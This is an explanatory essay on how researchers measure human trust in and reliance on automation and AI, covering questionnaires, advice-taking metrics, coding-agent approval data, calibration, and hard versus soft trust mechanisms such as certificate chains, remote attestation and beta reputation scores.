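Most questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements about a machine, on a scale of five or seven points. Some statements are about beliefs and others about willingness, and the researcher averages the answers into a score. A single question is quicker, so researchers can ask it repeatedly. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024), 80 people played a search game with software partners of varying ability and rated their trust from 1 to 9 after each of 63 rounds. The order in which people met the better and worse partners affected their ratings, an effect that a single questionnaire at the end would have missed.

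Many questionnaires now measure trust in machines, and they often use different names for the same thing. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, compared the most cited and best validated questionnaires, matched equivalent terms, and pooled the statistical results of studies that had used these questionnaires. They conclude that the field is converging on one model of how people's beliefs about a machine relate to each other.

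They also set standards for a good questionnaire. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related statements, should be at least 0.7 for a new scale and 0.8 for an established one. It should also be below 0.95, or even 0.9, because a very high value suggests that the statements repeat each other. McKnight, Carter and Clay's eight scales for Oracle Developer all scored above 0.9, so they may be repetitive by the stricter limit. Alpha also rises as researchers add statements. If every pair of statements correlates at 0.5, four statements give an alpha of 0.80 and ten give 0.91, even though the extra six are no better than the first four.

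Razin and Feigh limit their model to trust that people are conscious of and can report, and leave aside how such beliefs turn into decisions. Their result therefore helps people choose a questionnaire, but it does not show that a high score predicts reliance. The answers in such studies may also agree partly because the same people gave them all, often in one sitting.

### What researchers record

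Behavioural measures are just as varied. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Twenty of them used a two-step procedure, in which a person decides alone, then sees the AI's advice and can change her decision. Researchers can calculate how often her final decision agrees with the AI (the agreement fraction) and how often she changes her decision after seeing the advice (the switch fraction). A doctor who had already reached the AI's diagnosis raises the agreement fraction but not the switch fraction. If she sees the advice from the start, researchers can measure only agreement.

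Researchers can record when people take over from a machine that acts continuously, such as a car, or reduce its autonomy. Dekarske and colleagues describe an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which people drove a remote-controlled car and could choose how much it did by itself. When the car became less reliable, people both gave it less autonomy and reported less trust in it.

For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

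weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 40 sweets, sees an AI's estimate of 60, and changes her answer to 55. Her answer has moved 15 of the 20 sweets between her guess and the estimate, so the weight of the advice is 15/20, or 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it fully. It can also fall outside that range, reaching 1.25 if she changes her answer to 65 and −0.25 if she changes it to 35. If her first guess is the same as the AI's estimate, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

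An average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the AI's estimate, or that half the group copied it and the other half ignored it. The weight also does not depend on whether the advice was good. If the jar held 45 sweets, the woman who moved from 40 to 55 doubled her error.

### Two experiments with a military system

In his master's thesis, *The Effect of External Safeguards on Human-Information System Trust*, Fields (2001) tested part of McKnight and Chervany's model on military staff in two experiments with a simulated air-defence system. He left out trusting intention because asking people about it before each decision might have revealed what he was studying. He tested whether people's behaviour depended on their general trust in computers (disposition), their trust in computers for military operations (his version of the situational decision to trust), and an outside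 safeguard.

The first experiment analysed data from 55 operators of AWACS, the Air Force's airborne radar planes. Each defended a zone of airspace by sending unmanned aircraft to identify approaching planes. The computer labelled each plane friendly or hostile, and the operator could check the label by messaging a simulated AWACS crew. Fields treated not checking as trusting behaviour. He told some operators that a security team protecting the network was 90% effective, and others that it was 60% effective. Some operators also faced a simulated attack on the network, which made a friendly plane look hostile and a hostile plane look friendly.

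The measure was poor. Twenty operators shot down the friendly plane that looked hostile, while only three became suspicious and asked about it. Those who never asked may have trusted the computer, but some operators said afterwards that they had been too busy to check or had forgotten that they could.

Fields therefore made the task easier for the second experiment, in which 38 Air Force officers controlled missile sites. Before attacking a plane, they rated their confidence in its identity from 1 to 5. A high rating gained them more points for a correct decision and lost them more for a wrong one. Fields now counted their average rating as trusting behaviour. Fields also introduced the officers to two people who would supposedly attack and defend the network from the next room, and described the defender as either 97% or 57% effective. The attack, which only some officers faced, now disguised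 four friendly planes as hostile.

| Hypothesis | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People who trust computers in general also trust them for military operations | Supported (r = 0.37) | Supported (r = 0.60) |
| General trust in computers increases trusting behaviour | No clear effect (p = 0.40) | No clear effect (p = 0.76) |
| Trust in computers for military operations increases trusting behaviour | Weak support (p = 0.07) | Weak support (p = 0.08) |
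| A more effective safeguard increases trusting behaviour | No clear effect (p = 0.88) | Weak evidence of the opposite (p = 0.08) |
| An attack on the system's information reduces trusting behaviour | No clear effect (p = 0.82) | No clear effect (p = 0.97) |

Here *r* is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, and *p* is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if there were none. Researchers usually want *p* below 0.05, and none of the results for behaviour meet that threshold. Trust in computers for military operations came close both times and in the expected direction, which is somewhat more persuasive than one such result. It is less surprising that general trust did not clearly predict behaviour, because Fields entered both kinds of trust into the same calculation. He was therefore testing whether general trust adds anything once we know how far someone trusts computers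 for the job at hand.

The strangest result is that officers who heard that the defender was more effective tended to be less confident in the computer's labels. Fields suggests that they expected more and were more disappointed. But everyone also received a message from the defender about an attempted attack, and that warning deserves more attention if the defender is right 97% of the time rather than 57%, so lower confidence may have been sensible. Fields also accidentally left out the question checking whether officers remembered the defender's effectiveness, so some may have forgotten it.

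The second experiment's problem is more basic, because it measured reliance with a confidence rating, which is itself a statement of belief, although the points made it a little like a bet. The thesis is best read as a test, using two imperfect measures of behaviour, of whether trust in a particular use of computers matters more than trust in computers generally.

### Recent experiments with AI

*Show me the evidence* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. In this experiment, 208 people recruited online used a language model to check eight factual claims. They saw its verdict and level of certainty for each claim, and could open two documents it had used. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. At the end, they filled in a questionnaire about their trusting beliefs and intentions.

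People with higher trust scores used the AI's verdicts more often. The correlation was 0.425, so stated trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in use (0.425² ≈ 0.181). If both measures followed a bell curve, a person in the more trusting half of the group would have about a 64% chance of being in the more reliant half, compared with 50% if trust and use were unrelated. Stated trust is therefore useful for predicting the behaviour of a large group, but not much use for a single person.

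Even this figure needs some caution. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same positive overall correlation for the same experiment, but a negative correlation for each of the three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups did not differ noticeably in trust or in use of the AI, so combining them should not turn three negative correlations into a positive one. Reverse scoring in one of the calculations might explain the difference in sign, but the sizes do not match well either. The paper also renames the trust score "subjective reliance", so a hurried reader could think that the experiment compared two measures of reliance.

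If the positive correlation is right, the underlying link may be stronger than it looks, because eight choices are a rough measure of anyone's habits and rough measures weaken correlations. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.9 and the eight choices only 0.5, a true correlation of 0.63 would show up as about 0.425. However, people answered the questionnaire after making their choices. Someone who had just accepted seven of the AI's eight verdicts might have concluded that she must trust it, which would strengthen the correlation.

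The choices were also an imperfect measure of reliance. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A person who reads both documents and then clicks "use AI prediction" may be relying mostly on the documents.

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) measures people's intentions to rely on AI financial advice, not what they did with their money. People whose general trust in AI was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between people) scored 0.227 standard deviations higher on intended reliance, on average. This figure fell to 0.053 once the analysis included people's judgements of the particular advice, such as its quality and safety, and how much they trusted it. General trust seems to matter mainly because it affects how people judge the particular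 advice. This fits Fields's results, though neither study tested the effect of changing people's general trust.

Stated trust and reliance can respond differently to the same change. In Xie and colleagues' drone experiment, thinking the partner was human clearly raised stated trust but not delegation. People do tend to rely more on systems that they have heard or seen are more accurate, according to the experiments reviewed in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), but those experiments restricted advice to fixed formats. Nobody yet knows how well people adjust their reliance over many ordinary conversations, where a chatbot's fluent answers could reveal its competence or hide its mistakes. Chat logs help only a little, because they record what users write next but mostly not what users privately believe or later decide (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*,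 2026).

### Letting coding agents act without approval

Coding agents, which are AI programs that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, leave better records of behaviour. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before each such action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

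Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, they gave up one kind of control but kept another. By McKnight and Chervany's standard, which allows little use of control, a programmer who has turned off the prompts but watches every line is hardly showing more trust than one who clicks "approve" without looking.

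The figure may be higher for experienced users even if nobody's trust grew. People who dislike an agent probably stop using it long before their 750th session, so those who remain may have been more willing to rely on it from the start. Others may have wanted to turn off the prompts on the first day but taken a while to find the setting. Anthropic suggests trust builds gradually, but acknowledges that part of the change may come from users setting up the product as they prefer.

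According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users who kept permission prompts on approved 97% of requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Most requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so we would expect even careful users to approve most of them. But many users may have approved requests without reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe the same problem at Cursor, a rival maker of coding agents.

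Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one ordinary request changed into a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Fatigue seems a more likely explanation for the decline than growing trust. Fifty harmless requests are some evidence that the next one will be harmless, but anyone who read the command could have seen that it was dangerous. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most programmers. Anthropic published the result to support a product change, although that doesn't make the count wrong.

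Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Claude Code's plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges risky. Records of actions taken without a user's approval will now be weaker evidence of trust, because some users will have decided to let the agent act while others will never have changed the setting, as with the lane-keeping systems that nobody had switched off.

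### Why the measures diverge

Workload can push stated trust and reliance in opposite directions. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, in *In Automation We Trust?*, asked 126 students to choose a safe route for a simulated military convoy when an automated map and a human intelligence officer favoured different routes. Students who found the task more demanding reported less trust in the map. Yet earlier work by Biros, Daly and Gunsch had linked higher workload to more reliance on automation. Both results could be right, since a busy person may dislike depending on a tool she has no time to check. But the studies used different people and tasks, and the students' answers about workload were not very consistent (an alpha of 0.49). Pearson and colleagues recommend measuring trust and reliance in the same study, which would show whether the same people trust automation less but rely on it more when they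 are busy.

Reliance also depends on people's confidence in their own ability. Suppose two plant operators both rate their trust in a controller at 7 out of 10. One rates her own skill at 9 and runs the plant by hand, while the other rates hers at 4 and leaves the controller on. Their trust ratings alone would not explain the difference. John Lee and Neville Moray therefore asked operators about self-confidence as well as trust, and Razin and Feigh note that this approach remains popular. Fields did not measure self-confidence, but thought it might explain why the simulated attacks had so little effect. Officers who believed they could spot a false label may have carried on as before.

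When the stakes change, people may act differently without changing their opinion of the machine. Raees and Papangelis describe research suggesting that people are less likely to accept bad advice when a correct answer is worth more to them. Someone may check an AI's draft of an email to her boss but accept its guess about the mood of a tweet. If a questionnaire asks only whether she trusts "the assistant", the researcher won't know which tasks she had in mind.

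Stated trust predicts use even less well when people have no alternative to a system. *Trust in Management Information Systems (MIS)* proposes that how strongly people's intentions affect their use of a system depends on how much freedom they have at work. Suppose a company abolishes its old spreadsheets and makes everyone use a new program. The keenest and most suspicious employees will then have the same record of use, leaving no difference for their trust scores to predict. The suspicious employee might still keep a private spreadsheet to check the results, so a researcher would learn more by looking for such workarounds than by counting logins.

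The questions in many questionnaires are also too general. Claude Code's users approved nearly all of its commands but rejected more than a third of its plans, so no single answer to "Do you trust Claude Code?" could have predicted both. It would be better to ask a programmer whether she would let it delete files in a particular folder without checking, and then see whether she does. A question should predict an act better when it describes that act more closely, but it would then reveal little about what else she does with the agent.

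### Calibration, over-reliance and under-reliance

Even if people's stated trust perfectly matched their behaviour, they could still be wrong to rely on a machine. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the system's trustworthiness. Overtrust is trust that exceeds that trustworthiness, and undertrust is trust that falls short of it. Over-reliance and under-reliance describe behaviour. In experiments with AI advice, they usually mean accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, respectively.

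A questionnaire cannot detect overtrust by itself, because whether someone trusts too much depends on the machine. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 938 people about facial recognition in policing and biometric payments. They tried to make trust scores easier to interpret by comparing them with people's own descriptions, such as "I mostly trust it". They suggest that moderate-to-high trust is generally best and that complete trust may be a warning sign. Complete trust is a reasonable prompt to look more closely, but it can be well calibrated. A shopkeeper may be right to trust her calculator completely to add up, though even moderate trust would be misplaced if one of its keys were broken. Beltrão and colleagues stress that scores need interpreting in context, and say it remains uncertain how far a disposition to trust carries over into behaviour.

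How often people agree with a machine doesn't show whether they rely on it at the right times, and neither does their estimate of its accuracy. For example, imagine that Ana and Ben each judge 100 claims true or false with an AI that is right about 80 of them. Ana accepts all 80 correct verdicts and rejects the 20 wrong ones, so she gets every claim right. Ben accepts 60 correct verdicts and all 20 wrong ones, and rejects the other 20 correct verdicts. He gets only 60 claims right, fewer than the 80 he would have got by accepting everything. Yet both agreed with the AI 80 times, and both might estimate its accuracy at 80%, which would be perfectly calibrated. We can see that Ben trusts the AI at the wrong times only by comparing each of his decisions with the correct answer.

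Some experiments separate advice that changed a person's mind from advice she already agreed with. Raees and Papangelis describe an approach by Schemmer and colleagues that counts only cases where the person and the AI start with different answers and one of them is right.

| Her first answer | AI's advice | Her final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | She correctly relies on the AI |
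| Wrong | Right | Wrong | She under-relies on the AI |
| Right | Wrong | Right | She correctly relies on herself |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | She over-relies on the AI |

Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the AI's answer, out of the cases where she was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her own answer, out of the cases where she was initially right and the AI was wrong. Suppose a fact-checker starts out wrong on 20 claims that the AI gets right, and switches on 15 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 0.75. She also starts out right on 10 claims that the AI gets wrong, but keeps her answer on only 4, so her relative self-reliance is 0.4. She switches 75% of the time when she should and 60% when she shouldn't, so she is not much good at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

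Judging people case by case can be harsh, however. Suppose a fact-checker is right 70% of the time alone, the AI is right 90% of the time, and she cannot tell when it is wrong. Following it every time is the best she can do. Yet Raees and Papangelis argue that someone who follows a very accurate system on every decision is merely complying with it, not relying on it appropriately. The measures would also record over-reliance whenever the AI misled her. Those records would correctly show where her errors came from, but it would be unfair to conclude that she had trusted the AI too much.

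The testers who approved the dangerous command have less of an excuse, because they could have recognised the danger by reading it. We can call this over-reliance because the researchers knew the command was dangerous, which we could not learn from a log of ordinary approvals. The approvals do not establish whether the testers also overtrusted the agent. If they thought it would never propose anything harmful, a few examples of its mistakes might make them more careful. If they had simply stopped reading, they would need fewer approval requests, because they would click through a warning about the agent's mistakes too.

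## Hard trust and soft trust in networked systems

A technical check could have confirmed that the dangerous command came from the genuine coding agent, but not that it was wise to run it. This is the difference between hard and soft trust. Hard trust relies on technical verification, including certificates, cryptographic keys and attestation (a signed report from a device's hardware stating which software the device is running). Soft trust can draw on experience, reputation, recommendations and social judgement.

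### From hard security to hard trust

The terms "hard" and "soft" described security before they described trust. In 1996 Lars Rasmusson and Sverker Janson used "hard security" for mechanisms such as authentication and access control, and "soft security" for what they called social control. Jøsang explains why networks might need both. Traditional security protects an owner's data from outsiders, and the owner's policy determines who may do what. Online shoppers have the reverse problem because they need protection from the person offering them something. Often nobody has written down what counts as misconduct, and a misleading product description may not be illegal where the seller lives. The community therefore has to develop its own norms and praise or punish members accordingly.

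Abdul-Rahman and Hailes, two computer scientists at University College London, turned this into a model of trust a year after Rasmusson and Janson's work. In *Using Recommendations for Managing Trust in Distributed Systems*, they describe hard mechanisms as "all or nothing", since a firewall either lets a message through or doesn't. They point out that a digital signature on a program cannot show whether competent programmers wrote it, and that a valid certificate may belong to an industrial spy.

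In Abdul-Rahman and Hailes's distributed model, each agent keeps its own private ratings of others, from −1 (distrust) through 0 (ignorance) to 4 (complete trust), with a separate rating for each purpose. It also rates how good others are at recommending. Suppose Alice wants someone to service her car. She asks Bob, who knows no mechanics and passes the question to Cathy. Cathy gives Eric a rating of 3, with an expiry date. Bob sends the rating back to Alice, who decides for herself how to interpret it. Abdul-Rahman and Hailes wanted no central authority because they thought no single recommender could suit everyone on a large network.

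In a 2004 blog post, *Soft Trust and Hard Trust*, the researcher Paolo Massa defined hard trust as being certain that the person who phoned or emailed was Alice. He defined soft trust as trusting Alice to help in a crisis, or trusting her judgement about films. Massa admitted that these definitions were not very precise.

In *On the design of a new trust model for mobile agent security*, Lin, Varadharajan and colleagues (2004) applied the terms hard trust and soft trust to programs that move from one computer to another. They criticised existing models for dealing only with hard trust, which relied on cryptography and trusted third parties, and proposed managing soft trust as well. Lin and Varadharajan (2007) continued this work in *A Hybrid Trust Model for Enhancing Security in Distributed Systems*. In *Dynamic trust enhanced security model for trusted platform based services*, Nagarajan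 and Varadharajan (2011) based hard trust on measurements of a computer's software and soft trust on past experience and recommendations.

These authors use the terms differently. Massa separates hard and soft trust by the question being asked. Hard trust concerns whether this is Alice, and soft trust concerns whether Alice is any good. Nagarajan and Varadharajan separate them by the kind of evidence used to answer the same question, such as whether a computer is running unmodified software. A man who recognises Alice's voice on the phone has hard trust in Massa's sense, but soft trust in Nagarajan and Varadharajan's, because nothing technical has confirmed who she is. Jøsang's soft security is narrower still, since it requires a community. A buyer who quietly stops using a bad seller has acted on soft trust, but she contributes to soft security only if she tells someone.

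Going by the evidence seems more useful, because an engineer can then ask how each piece of evidence might be wrong.

### Checking a certificate chain

Suppose a customer opens her bank's website. Before the page loads, her browser checks who is at the other end:

1. The bank's server sends a certificate, a small file containing the site's domain name, a public key, an expiry date and the digital signature of the certificate authority that issued it.
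2. The browser checks that the name matches the address she is visiting and that the certificate has not expired.
3. It uses the authority's public key to check the signature. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the authority signed it.
4. The authority usually has a certificate of its own, with a signature from another authority. The browser repeats the check up the chain until it reaches a root authority, whose key came with the browser or the operating system.
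5. It may also check whether an authority has since revoked any of these certificates.
6. The server signs some fresh data from this connection, which proves that it holds the private key that goes with the public key in the certificate.

If every step succeeds, the customer is connected to someone who holds the right private key, and an authority her browser accepts has vouched that the key belongs with that domain name. For most people, the list of root authorities is a structural assurance they have never looked at.

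The check cannot show that the domain belongs to her bank. A fraudster can register a similar name and get a valid certificate for it. Banks used to tell customers to look for the padlock, but Jøsang noted in 2007 that browsers displayed it on phishing sites too. He concluded that the technology provided no practical authentication. That is a little too strong, since it does authenticate the domain name, but he is right that most customers wanted to know whether the site belonged to their bank. The check also does not establish whether a thief has copied the private key, whether the authority was careful, or whether the bank treats its customers fairly.

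Researchers disagree about whether trust can pass along such a chain. Abdul-Rahman and Hailes call it an error to assume that if Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Cathy, then Alice trusts Cathy. Jøsang thinks trust can pass along a chain, but only if every link except the last is trust in someone's ability to recommend, the last is trust in someone's ability to do the job, and the job stays the same throughout. For example, if Alice trusts Bob with her child and Bob trusts Eric with his car, we can't infer anything about whether Alice trusts Eric. Abdul-Rahman and Hailes also let Alice use recommendations and object only to a protocol that makes the decision for her, so they disagree with Jøsang less than it first appears.

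A certificate chain can meet Jøsang's conditions if its only purpose is to match names with keys. A customer who concludes from a valid chain that her bank is solvent breaks those conditions by changing the purpose partway along the chain.

PGP, a program for encrypting email, lets users decide whose signatures to accept. By default it treats a new key as valid if one person whom the user "always" trusts has signed it, or two people whom she "usually" trusts. The software checks the signatures, but only the user can judge whether those people are careful about what they sign, so her confidence in the key is partly hard trust and partly soft. In practice, according to Jøsang, many people filled their key collections with strangers' keys, so the trust ratings no longer meant much, though the encryption still worked.

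### Attesting a device

The bank's certificate contains nothing about the software on its server, which could be full of malware. Remote attestation tries to fill this gap. Nagarajan and Varadharajan, in *Modelling Dynamic Trust with Property Based Attestation in Trusted Platforms*, describe how it works on a computer with a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that identifies the machine and stores secrets. With one or two details that they leave out, the steps are:

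1. As the computer starts, it measures each software component by calculating a hash, a short string that would almost certainly be different if anyone had altered the component.
2. It stores these measurements in the chip, where ordinary software cannot rewrite them.
3. Another party asks for a report, and normally includes a random number so that the computer cannot send an old one.
4. The computer replies with the measurements, which the chip has signed, and a list of the components.
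5. The other party checks the signature and compares each measurement with the value it expects.

In *Remote Platform Attestation*, Ding, Gu and colleagues break any such procedure down into a root of trust (here the chip), an objective, a measurement and a process. The objective matters because a matching hash shows only that a component is the expected one. The component may still have bugs, and every machine that passes will have the same ones.

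Hashes are also awkward because they change with every update, and a list of all the acceptable ones is hard to keep. Some researchers proposed attesting properties instead. A certification authority tests a component and issues a certificate stating that software with this hash has a certain property, such as keeping stored data encrypted. The other party can then ask for the property without recognising the hash.

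Nagarajan and Varadharajan identify three uncertainties that neither version resolves. The measurements describe the computer when it started, which may be months ago, and updates or attackers may have changed the software since. The authority tests each component separately, perhaps on its own machine, so two components that each have the property alone could lose it when installed together, even though their hashes would still match. The authority may also be careless or dishonest, or reliable about one property but not another.

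The report also serves whoever asks for it, who may not be the computer's owner. Jøsang mentions critics who fear that companies will use these chips to tie people to particular vendors, and considers "trusted computing" a misleading name for the technology.

### The beta reputation score

The simplest soft mechanism is to count how often things went well. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, turn the counts into a score. If *r* is the number of good outcomes and *s* the number of bad ones, the score is

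(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

An online seller who has handled 8 orders well and 2 badly has a success rate of 0.8 but scores 9/12, or 0.75. The score is lower because the formula adds one imaginary good order and one imaginary bad one, which pulls every score towards 0.5. This effect is large after one order and shrinks to almost nothing after a thousand.

The imaginary orders come from probability theory. Assume the seller has some fixed but unknown chance *p* of handling any order well, and that before seeing any orders we consider every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *r* good orders and *s* bad ones, the probability density of each value is proportional to

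*p*^*r* (1 − *p*)^*s*.

This is a beta distribution, and its mean is the score. For our seller the curve peaks at 0.8, but it stretches further below the peak than above it, so the mean is 0.75. The standard deviation is 0.12, so her true rate is still quite uncertain. With 80 good orders and 20 bad ones, the standard deviation would be 0.04.

Jøsang and Ismail also allow for outcomes that are partly good. A buyer who was half satisfied can add 0.5 to each count, and an operator can give expensive orders more weight than cheap ones. The operator combines the ratings of several buyers by adding them up, which works only if nobody counts the same order twice. If one buyer reports 5 good orders and 1 bad, and another reports 3 good and 1 bad, the seller again has 8 good and 2 bad.

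A single score can hide how ratings are spread. Jøsang compares a seller who gets ten average ratings with one who gets five of the worst and five of the best. On a scale from 0 to 1, both score 0.5, though most buyers would want to know which seller they were dealing with. He proposes keeping a separate count for each level of rating, which takes up more of the screen.

### The same record in subjective logic

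The score also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Earlier we had two shopkeepers who both put a translation program's chance of success at 0.95, one after checking a thousand translations and the other by guessing. Subjective logic, which Jøsang developed, can tell them apart. It expresses an opinion as belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which always add up to 1:

*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

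*d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

*u* = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

For the seller with 8 good orders and 2 bad, belief is 8/12 (0.667), disbelief is 2/12 (0.167) and uncertainty is 2/12 (0.167). Disbelief and uncertainty are equal by coincidence, because her number of bad orders happens to match the constant 2 that the formula uses for uncertainty. A third bad order would raise disbelief above uncertainty.

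| Good and bad orders | Success rate | Beta score | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | None | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.8 | 0.794 | 0.784 | 0.196 | 0.020 |

To get back to a single number, we add part of the uncertainty to the belief:

expected value = *b* + *au*

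Here *a* is the base rate, the chance we would give a seller we knew nothing about. With *a* at 0.5, the seller's expected value is 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.167, or 0.75, the same as her beta score. The shopkeeper who checked 1,000 translations and found 950 correct has an uncertainty of about 0.002. The shopkeeper who guessed has an uncertainty of 1 and a base rate of 0.95. Their expected values are almost identical, so only the uncertainty distinguishes them.

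### False ratings, fresh identities and sudden changes

These calculations assume that the ratings are honest. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from rating each other and partly from honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying, but he would not have detected the fraud from their ratings.

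One defence is to give more weight to raters with good reputations. Suppose Alice's belief in Bob's advice is only 0.5, and Bob reports the opinion we calculated for the seller. Alice multiplies his belief and disbelief by 0.5 and counts the rest as uncertainty, which gives her 0.333, 0.083 and 0.583. The expected value falls from 0.75 to 0.625, closer to what she would think of a stranger. With this method, she ignores a known liar's report, as she would that of someone she has never met, and doesn't assume the opposite. This defence would not have caught the men on eBay, whose reputations as raters presumably looked fine.

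Another defence is to rate the raters. On Slashdot, a technology news site, some users moderate comments, others judge whether the moderators were fair, and the staff can overrule both. Jøsang thinks this works relatively well, though the site keeps having to adjust it. Google faced the same problem with links, which its search engine counted as recommendations. People filled public forums with links to their own sites, and in 2005 Google introduced a tag that forum owners could add to stop the links from counting. Jøsang expected website owners to start tagging honest links as well, for selfish reasons, which would leave Google with fewer real recommendations.

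A bad reputation also does little harm to someone who can drop it. A seller with 2 good orders and 8 bad ones scores 0.25, but she can return to 0.5 by opening a new account. The operator could lower the base rate so that newcomers start at, say, 0.2, but then honest newcomers have to work their way up from a low score they did nothing to deserve. Jøsang suggests starting newcomers at the community's average, with an adjustment if the operator wants to make joining easier or harder.

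When accounts are easy to create, one person can also pose as many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Jøsang and Ismail set this problem aside by assuming that some form of authentication is in place and that nobody can change identity. Their soft mechanism therefore depends on a fairly demanding hard one, since a certificate shows only that an account holder controls a key, and one person can hold many keys.

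The remaining weakness is the assumption that *p* is fixed, since a seller can behave well for a year and then stop sending the goods. Jøsang and Ismail propose that the operator multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor, a number from 0 to 1, each time a new rating arrives. When a seller with 25 good orders then has 5 bad ones, her score without forgetting drops from 0.96 to 0.81, which is still fairly high. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it drops from 0.91 to 0.56.

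Forgetting also limits how high a seller's score can go, however. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the counts can never add up to more than 10, so even a perfect seller cannot score above 11/12, or about 0.92. A buyer who insisted on 0.95 would never buy anything. No forgetting factor protects the first buyer whose goods fail to arrive, and a swindler who has planned well, like the men with the painting, needs to cheat only one buyer.

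### Authorising a platform with both

Hybrid models combine hard and soft trust to try to offset the weaknesses of each. Krishna and Varadharajan (2011) observe in *A hybrid trust model for authorisation using trusted platforms* that authorisation systems usually check whether a user has permission but assume that the user's computer will behave as expected. They propose using hard and soft trust to assess the computer as well.

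Nagarajan and Varadharajan work through such a decision in their paper on property-based attestation. An online games company wants to know whether a player's copy of the game is unmodified, because players cheat by altering it. The company admits the player if its belief that the copy is unmodified is above 0.5.

1. The player's computer presents a certificate for the game, and the certificate is valid. The company counts this as complete belief, then reduces it according to its record with the certifier (12 good experiences and 1 uncertain) and the age of that record. Belief is now 0.82.
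2. The company's own record with the player is 15 good experiences, 2 bad and 2 uncertain. This record is 42 days old, so the company discounts it too, which leaves a belief of 0.70.
3. It multiplies the two beliefs and gets 0.57. On this evidence alone, the player would get in.
4. Two other games companies report on him. One has had 3 good experiences and 15 bad, the other 2 good and 20 bad. With equal weights and some allowance for age, their reports come to a belief of 0.08 and a disbelief of 0.55.
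5. Combining everything gives a belief of 0.42, a disbelief of 0.37 and an uncertainty of 0.20. The company refuses him.

The player passed the technical check but was turned away because of his reputation. This is reasonable if he tends to alter the game after his computer has started, which the measurements would miss. But the decision now depends on whether the other two companies are honest. If they resented losing a good customer, they could give false reports about him to keep him out of other companies' games.

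A good reputation cannot make up for an invalid certificate. The company treats an invalid certificate as complete disbelief, and because it multiplies beliefs, its direct belief in the player falls to zero however well he has behaved before. Recommendations do not help either, because the rule for combining opinions gives no weight to an uncertain opinion when the other is completely certain. In effect, a player must pass the hard check and also have good enough soft evidence.

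The model also has to update trust after a mistake, which is difficult when the source of the mistake is unclear. If an admitted player turns out to have a modified game, the certifier may have been wrong, or the player may have changed the game after the measurement. With no history, the company records a bad experience with the property and uncertain ones with both the certifier and the measurement. If it fully trusts the certifier and already distrusts measurements from this computer, it blames the measurement. If it knows that something else on the computer has changed in the meantime, it records an uncertain experience instead.

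Some of the details are less convincing. The model adds uncertainty as a record ages, but in a fresh record it counts only uncertain experiences as uncertainty, so a single good experience produces complete belief. Jøsang and Ismail's version would give a belief of 0.333 and an uncertainty of 0.667, which seems much more sensible. To pass the threshold, an opinion must also have less uncertainty than the threshold does. The company's threshold has no uncertainty, so read literally the rule would exclude everybody, and the example evidently leaves out this requirement. Nagarajan and Varadharajan built a working version of the system, but the games company is an illustration, not a trial.

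### Identity and reputation for AI agents

AI agents have made these problems more pressing, because an agent may have to choose between thousands of unfamiliar agents and pay one of them without asking anybody. Google's A2A protocol, published in 2025, lets agents find and message each other but does not establish which of them deserve trust. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should be more than a name or a wallet address, and should tie together the agent's operator, software version, permitted tasks, spending authority and evidence of past behaviour.

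The largest attempt so far is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. Its first contracts went live on Ethereum in January 2026. The standard has three parts. An identity registry gives each agent a permanent number, a reputation registry stores feedback from clients, and a validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, including attestation from secure hardware.

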